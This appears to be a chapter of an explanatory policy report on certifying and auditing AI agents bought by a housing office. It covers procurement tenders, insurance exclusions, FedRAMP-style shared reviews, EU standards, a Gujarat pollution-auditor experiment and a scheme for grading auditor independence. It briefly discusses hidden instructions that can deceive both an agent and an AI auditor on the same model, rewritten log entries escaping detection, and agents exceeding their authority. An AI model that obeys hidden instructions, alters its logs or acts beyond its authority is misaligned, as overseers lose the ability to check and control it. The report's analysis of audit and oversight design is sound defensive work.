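A vendor can still sell the housing office an agent without holding any of these certificates. That could change if large buyers asked for a certificate in their tenders, insurers refused cover without one, governments accepted one in place of their own review, or the law favoured vendors who follow a standard. More vendors would then seek a certificate only because they need one, and those vendors would have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor.

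### Tenders and the example of payment cards

A single buyer seldom has enough influence to make a vendor get certified. Suppose a certificate costs a vendor $60,000 a year and each contract earns it $20,000. The vendor would rather lose one customer than pay for the certificate, but it would pay if ten customers required it.

SOC 2 spread this way, and TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* predicts that the testing of advanced AI will follow. It advises buyers to ask in tenders for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and summaries of AI safety tests, but lists no certificate for agents. *One year on* (2026), from the British trade association techUK, reports that purchasing teams increasingly treat AI governance as a contract requirement. It gives no figures, and some techUK members sell assurance.

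A requirement spreads faster when one powerful party can impose it on everybody. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, is a well-known example. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks introduced it in 2004. They require it of the banks that process card payments, and the banks require it of merchants through their contracts. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. A merchant that loses its contract can no longer take cards. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside firm, while most small ones assess themselves by questionnaire.

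Agents have no equivalent of the card networks. The big model providers come closest, since most widely used agents run on their models. They could require certification in their terms of use, but they would lose income from the vendors they turned away, and those vendors could switch to open models.

A compulsory certificate can also fail. An assessor certified the American retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began stealing card details from its tills, and by mid-December they had taken the details of about 40 million cards.

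### Insurers have started with exclusions

An insurer could make certification necessary by refusing to cover uncertified agents. So far, the standard exclusions apply to generative AI whether or not it is certified.

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

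| Exclusion | Removes cover for harm from generative AI in the form of |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Insurers have been able to use Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create "content or responses". An AI housing agent fits that definition however well its vendor has tested it. If the agent told a resident to ignore a smell of gas and an explosion followed, a policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion might not pay.

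Most of the agent's mistakes would waste residents' time or lose them money without injuring anyone. Businesses insure against claims over such mistakes with errors and omissions policies, which cover professional work. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies too.

Nobody knew in July 2026 how many insurers had adopted Verisk's exclusions, although more were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, but that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could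 cause "real confusion and uncertainty". On 3 December, *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, found that insurers had still not widely adopted AI exclusions for victims of cyber attacks.

An insurance exclusion leads to certification only if another insurer sells the excluded cover and asks for evidence first. When insurers excluded cyber risks from general policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. American building contractors have no state-approved policy that replaces the excluded AI cover, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

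Replacement cover is starting to appear elsewhere. From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. It would cover, for example, an agent that exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and that before issuing a policy, insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely errors are. An insurer that runs its own tests may not need a certificate from anyone else. techUK reports that insurers consider assurance when they decide on cover, but this is a weaker incentive than refusing to cover any uncertified agent.

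The housing office should therefore ask its own insurer in writing, before each renewal, whether the policy covers what the agent does.

### One review for many agencies

FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, has reduced repeated reviews since 2011. An independent assessor tests a service against a fixed set of security controls, and the government reviews the results and authorises the service. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment file. Since 2022, federal law has required them to presume that the assessment is adequate, although each agency still decides whether to use the service. The provider must keep monitoring its security and report significant changes.

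A similar scheme for agents would save small vendors from repeating the same tests for every city. But a cloud storage service is much the same for each customer, while an agent's behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and documents that each buyer adds:

| Evidence that many cities could reuse | Evidence that the housing office still needs |
|---|---|
| How the vendor controls its staff's access | Which tenancy records the agent's database account can change |
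| How the agent resists a standard set of attacks | Whether a neighbour can get a tenant's new address |
| How often the agent handles common requests correctly | Whether it follows the office's own rules on appeals |

FedRAMP assesses security, so its authorisation of a cloud service doesn't show that an agent running there gives correct answers. American cities would also need somebody to run the shared review. GovRAMP could be a natural choice, since it already runs one for cloud security.

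### Standards under EU law

In the European Union, vendors of high-risk systems will be presumed to comply with the law if they follow a harmonised standard, such as the planned one on logging, once the EU has cited it. Vendors can use another method, but they will have to show that it is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard.

This wouldn't necessarily lead to outside testing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that the AI Act lets some vendors of high-risk systems assess themselves and requires others to use an outside body. For most of the listed uses, including decisions on public benefits, the vendor assesses itself. AIUC-1 can't create the legal presumption, because harmonised standards come from the European standards bodies at the Commission's request. The housing agent is also probably not high-risk,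 so its vendor would have no duty to meet.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Merchants normally choose and pay their PCI DSS assessors, and cloud providers do the same under FedRAMP. These assessors therefore have the same reason to be lenient as SOC 2 accountants and AIUC-1 auditors. Making a certificate compulsory gives vendors a stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor.

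The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditing firm to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet a typical audit cost about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking all the required samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

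Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things there for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
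3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of these plants, without warning the auditors, so that they could compare the two groups:

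| Measurement | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for dust and soot at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that audits put within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for dust and soot, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Many auditors had evidently reported a number just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without attracting attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned, so better auditors can't explain the whole difference.

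About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) The drop was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

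Only the worst polluters reacted to more honest reports, probably because the regulator was much more likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no group of plants had the other changes without the bonus that year. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor chosen by the plant would still want to please it, and one paid too little would still skip the work. The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

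### How far the result applies to agents

The basic conflict is the same, and audits in Gujarat were cheap, which is also a complaint about SOC 2 reports. A scheme for agents could copy the remedy. An accreditation body or a group of cities would pick the auditor at random, pay it a fixed fee from a fund that vendors finance, and have another firm repeat one audit in five.

Even a few repeats can expose an auditor who cheats often. If five of an auditor's ten reports are false and the scheme repeats two at random, it has a 78% chance of picking at least one false report. If only one report is false, the chance is 20%. These figures assume that the second firm always recognises a false report. The accountants' peer reviews are a weaker check because reviewers mainly inspect an auditor's files, whereas the engineering colleges took new measurements.

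Repeating an agent test is harder than measuring smoke again, because the vendor may have changed the model within ten days and results vary randomly between runs. A scheme could solve both problems by requiring the vendor to keep the tested version and test configuration available, and by agreeing in advance how many runs the second firm needs to tell a false report from random variation.

Enforcement is a bigger difference. The Gujarat regulator could order a plant's electricity to be cut off, while the housing office can only withhold payment or end its contract. Without a regulator to require random assignment of auditors, vendors also have to agree to it, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to agree. Large buyers could overcome this by accepting only certificates from auditors the vendor didn't choose.

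The experiment also dealt with auditors who misreported a suitable measurement. An honest auditor can still give an agent a test that is too easy or omits the tool that changes contact details, and random assignment wouldn't improve that test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which probably applies to complex agents. They also warn that effects could fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

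### How to grade an auditor's independence

Choosing a different auditor may achieve little if the auditor uses the same AI model as the agent. A hidden instruction that deceives the agent may deceive the auditor's model too. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading every audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on three separate scales:

| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the auditor's AI shares with the agent | E: where the evidence comes from |
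|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the agent | Model family and version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some components, such as tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most the cloud service | Signed logs with checkpoints held by an outsider |
| 3 | A firm that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran |

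If the auditor or the vendor won't disclose its model, S can be no higher than 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

grade = min(*P*, *S*, *E*)

Suppose the housing agent's vendor pays an outside firm to check the agent's signed logs. The firm uses the same model and tools as the agent, so the audit scores 2, 0 and 2, and its grade is 0. If the firm switches to another company's model and tools, the grade rises to 2.

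To estimate what such a change is worth, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed:

chance = *d* × *c* × *e*

Here *d* is the probability that the auditor reports a fault it has found, and *c* is the probability that its AI catches the fault. The last factor, *e*, is 1 if the evidence is good enough to reveal that kind of fault and 0 if it isn't.

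They assume that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds. They also assume that 90% of an AI reviewer's misses have a cause it shares with an agent built on the same model. The reviewer then catches only about 10% of the faults that the agent missed. With a different company's model, it catches about 51%. For a hidden instruction in a resident's message, the two audits compare like this:

| Auditor's model | Calculation | Chance of finding and reporting the fault |
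|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | 0.9 × 0.099 × 1 | 8.9% |
| From another company | 0.9 × 0.509 × 1 | 45.8% |

If the auditor had only logs that the vendor controls, *e* would be 0 for a fault such as a rewritten log entry, and the auditor would miss it under either model.

These percentages come from a mathematical model, not audits of real agents, and Ghanem and Al-Bander chose most of the model's values themselves. They based the figure for different companies' models on a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent judges. Those judges were rating text, so the result may be a poor guide to audits. In another of the paper's examples, an internal team with the same model family finds 5.9% of such faults, but other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%. The formula also leaves out false alarms and any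 faults that human auditors find themselves.

Ranking audits by their lowest score can put them in the wrong order. In the model, an internal team with scores of 1, 3 and 3 finds at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, compared with 45.8% for an outside firm that scores 2, 2 and 2. A buyer should therefore ask for all three scores. Even without the formula, the office can ask who paid the auditor, which model did the checking and who could have altered the logs.

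### Britain's plan to train the auditors first

The British government has tried to improve the assurance market before making certificates compulsory. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, and outside assurance firms make up a relatively small part of it.

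ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' institute, describes the options the government considered:

| Option | What it would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual auditor's skills | Few suitable courses and no settled list of skills |
| Process certification | One method, such as performance testing | Cost to small firms, and standards that may soon be out of date |
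| Accreditation | The whole assurance firm | Few technical standards to assess it against |

The government chose to start with the people who carry out assurance. It considered the market too young for general requirements on assurance firms, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). It also promised a skills framework, work on what information auditors need from vendors, and £11 million for new assurance methods.

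In January 2026 the UK government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, with £10.5 million of public money (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). In June it launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the founding members. The consortium has one year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that auditors need.

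All three tasks were still in progress in September 2026, according to techUK. Britain had no professional body to set standards for AI auditors, and without common benchmarks buyers could hardly compare assurance firms' claims. An earlier techUK article, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, names AI auditing as the likely starting point for professional certification, but a British housing office can't yet ask for a certified AI auditor under this plan. The work on information may help the office sooner, because an auditor can't check much without seeing the agent's instructions or change records.

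Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the government's September 2026 toolkit for public bodies on managing AI risks recommends testing by people outside the project team, but doesn't specify how independent they must be or whether anyone could alter the logs they use.

### What to standardise now

Britain's caution has a cost, because without a common standard buyers can't easily compare bids and vendors can't reuse much of their evidence.

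A bad test can do more harm once it is compulsory. If a regulator had required agents to pass τ-bench's original airline tasks, a vendor could have lost points because its agent correctly refused to cancel a flight. Vendors would then have had a reason to train agents to break the airline's policy. Compulsory standards also change slowly, while methods of attacking agents can change much faster. The card industry published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022, but some of its new requirements became compulsory only three years later.

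The sensible compromise is to standardise the evidence now and keep the tests easy to replace:

| Make compulsory now | Review at least every year |
|---|---|
| The fields of a test record, including every failure | The tasks and attacks |
| The values that a log must contain for each action | The required success rates |
| Notice of model changes and failed retests | The list of changes that require a retest |
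| Disclosure of who chose and paid the auditor | The auditor's models and testing tools |

A tender can follow the same division. The housing office could ask for a current certificate "or equivalent evidence", and also run its own hidden test on every bidder's agent. That wording would let a small vendor qualify with good records, and would allow certificates from schemes that compete with AIUC-1. Public buyers in the EU generally have to accept equivalent evidence anyway.

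Frequent updates also need some supervision, so each new release should list any removed tests and the reasons for removing them. If a removed test matters to its residents, the housing office can then keep it in its own hidden set.
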